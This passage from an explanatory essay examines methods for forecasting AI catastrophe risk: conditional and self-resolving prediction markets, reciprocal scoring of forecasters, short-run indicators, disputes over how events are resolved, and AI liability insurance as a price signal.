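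The expert panel's comparison of slow and rapid AI progress has the same weakness. Its median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times higher in the rapid scenario. Some of that difference might come from things that accompany rapid progress, such as a race between countries, rather than from the speed itself.

Astral Codex Ten suggests adding a second pair of markets, where traders bet on the first pair's prices the day before the decision. By then, traders will know whether AI systems are dangerous, so the first pair's prices will reflect only the effect of the law.

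| | If the law passes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Risk according to ordinary conditional prices | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| Expected price on the day before the vote | 3.7% | 7.4% |

The second row shows the halving correctly. The method still fails if lawmakers know something on the day of the vote that traders don't. It also needs enough people to bet in four markets, and bettors only get their money back, without a profit, if the condition they bet on isn't met. According to Asterisk, Metaculus has tried conditional questions, but the people who might use the answers have not taken them up.

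A forecaster can answer the causal question directly. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, recommend asking for the probability of an outcome if the policy took effect immediately and nothing else changed, then comparing it with the probability under current policy. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters in a pilot survey what would happen in several scenarios where AI speeds up its own development. But only one future will happen, so at least one forecast in each comparison can never be scored.

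### What counts as the event

Many events in AI happen in a form that nobody quite foresaw. The panel's question about governments restricting an AI release covers only restrictions on the initial public release. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count because the models were already out. Someone who had foreseen that the government would step in could therefore still have lost a bet on the question.

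Attribution is another problem. The panel expected major harm to come most often from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and from cyberattacks. If a power grid fails after an engineer accepts an AI system's faulty code, people will disagree about whether AI caused the failure.

Even a small risk of a wrong ruling matters for rare events. If the true chance is 1%, a 2% risk of a mistaken Yes roughly triples the contract's value.

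Exchanges have already had such disputes over simpler events. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Polymarket decided that this was not an invasion, because its rules required an attempt to control territory. Astral Codex Ten describes another case, in which a market on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town relied on a research institute's maps. Hours before settlement, an unapproved edit showed the town as captured. Polymarket ruled Yes, the edit disappeared and the institute dismissed a staff member. A market on AI incidents that relied on one small organisation's database could fail in the same way. Astral Codex Ten suggests that language models could help by writing rules for every odd case, a task people find too tedious.

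Some questions define the event but leave a panel to decide whether it has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asks whether a majority of panel members will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The question defines this as a commercial AI system that outperforms top professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that a majority will agree and, if so, expects this to happen around 2050. Forecasters therefore have to predict who will be on the panel and what they will think, as well as what AI will be able to do.

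This kind of question is also easy to misreport. The panel's first report presented the results as probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panel members would choose each description in 2030. Someone who is sure that 30% of members will call progress rapid would answer 30%, even if they see almost no chance that a majority will. After critics pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

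### Short-term signs

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes combining two substitutes for a distant outcome. One is a set of indicators that settle soon. Each indicator should be closely related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to the others, so that each adds information.

An indicator helps only if it is much more likely when the catastrophe is coming than when it isn't. If the chances are 60% and 50%, seeing the indicator multiplies the odds by 1.2 and raises an estimate of 1% to 1.2%. Raising 1% to 10% takes a factor of 11, and indicators that strong are hard to find. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who were most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their forecasts of 45 shorter-run indicators, so how those indicators turn out will not show which camp is right about extinction.

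### Scoring forecasters on each other

The other substitute is reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its long-run questions. The organiser divides good forecasters into separate teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Scores are ready within days, so forecasters don't have to wait until 2100 or survive a catastrophe to be paid. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully, the best way to match its answer is to do the same.

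Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested this on ten questions that settled within a month, such as the number of new Covid-19 cases and the price of oil. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes by forecasting accurately, another by matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group knew that a lottery would decide its prizes.

| Group | People | Median error (lower is better) |
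|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Paid for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

The errors are on a scale where zero is the control group's mean. The two paid groups were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. On a measure that also scored how people spread their estimates, the group paid for matching did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy (p = 0.03). The experiment shows that people try about as hard to match good forecasters as to match reality. Because the questions covered ordinary quantities a few weeks ahead, it doesn't show that good forecasters are right about rare events decades away.

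Karger and colleagues point out that, under this method, three people trying to agree on the death toll from pandemics over the next century could all say zero, and none would gain by changing their answer alone. They suggest including at least one person whom everyone knows to be diligent. Participants also have reason to ignore anything that the other team won't know. Large teams fix this for a fact in a little-read newspaper, because if each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding it, the team will miss it only 0.5% of the time. But an AI company's employee who knows an unpublished test result would still be paid to leave it out, whereas on an exchange they would earn money by trading on it.

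In the 2022 tournament, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities to catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may be better forecasters, or just better at guessing what the typical participant thinks.

### Markets that settle themselves

A market can use the same idea. In the design of Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, people arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and give their own probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The final report then stands in for the truth. If it is r, someone who moved the probability from q₀ to q₁ receives

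b[r ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))]

Each payment is what the LMSR would pay on average if the event's probability were r, the final report. With b at $100, a person who raises the estimate from 10% to 20% gains $4.44 if the final report is 20% and loses $3.67 if it is 10%. The last few people receive a flat fee because they are too close to the end to be scored fairly.

They are too close because someone can gain by exaggerating if the final reporter will believe the exaggeration. Each later report that brings new information weakens this influence. Under the formula, when δ = 0.1 and η = 0.1 (weak clues, each with at least a 10% chance of appearing), a participant can expect the final report to differ from their own honest estimate by at most about nine percentage points if 30 informative reports come later, and by at most one point if 52 do.

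The proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that participants start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly and hold clues that are independent given the truth. Forecasters of AI catastrophe start with very different beliefs, and most of them have read the same arguments. One advantage of the design is that participants earn nothing if they all repeat the opening number. But Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the design on people, and they call such tests the most important next step.

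*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, is more doubtful, arguing that a market without an outside outcome is a bubble because the price depends only on what later traders will say. The closest thing to a trial was a market on whether scientific results would replicate. Its organisers settled it on the final prices because the experiments took too long, and those prices were right in 75% of cases. The review rightly discounts this result because the traders had expected real outcomes to decide their pay.

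### Insurers as dealers

An insurer that covers a company for harm done by its AI systems is an accountable price-setter, because it quotes a price, takes the other side of the bet and pays if the harm occurs. A few insurers already sell such cover. Munich Re has insured against poor performance by AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Other insurers are pulling back. In January 2026, the American firm Verisk introduced standard clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI.

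Insurance avoids several of the problems with long-range bets. Policies usually last a year, so customers don't lock up money for a decade, and the insurer can change its price at each renewal. It can also inspect a customer's test results and logs before quoting a price, which gives it information that a bookmaker could get only by losing bets.

Outsiders learn much less from an insurance premium than from a bookmaker's odds. Suppose a company pays $40,000 a year for a policy that pays $5 million if its AI system causes a serious accident. The premium is 0.8% of the payout. If the insurer expects to spend 60% of its premiums on claims and the rest on costs and profit, the implied probability of an accident that year is 0.48%, but at 50% it is 0.40%. Insurers seldom publish their premiums or expected claims. Real policies also cover losses of many sizes, so the premium reflects the average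 cost of claims rather than the chance of one event.

Outsiders usually can't correct an insurance premium by trading. Insurance law generally requires buyers to have something to lose from the event, so an outside researcher who thinks the premium is too low can't buy the policy. Someone who thinks it is too high can only decline to buy, much as a bookmaker's customers can seldom take the other side of a bet. Competition from other insurers is the main check on the premium.

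The model breaks down for catastrophe because AI failures may all happen together. If accidents are independent, an insurer with 10,000 such policies and a 0.5% risk on each expects 50 claims a year, give or take seven. If all the customers use the same AI system and a single fault can affect them all, the insurer might face a 0.5% chance of 10,000 claims, which would cost $50 billion. Insurers therefore cap what they pay and exclude the largest shared losses, so their premiums contain no forecast of those losses. An insurer with $2 billion of capital that did cover them would lose $2 billion whether the claims came to $3 billion or $50 billion.
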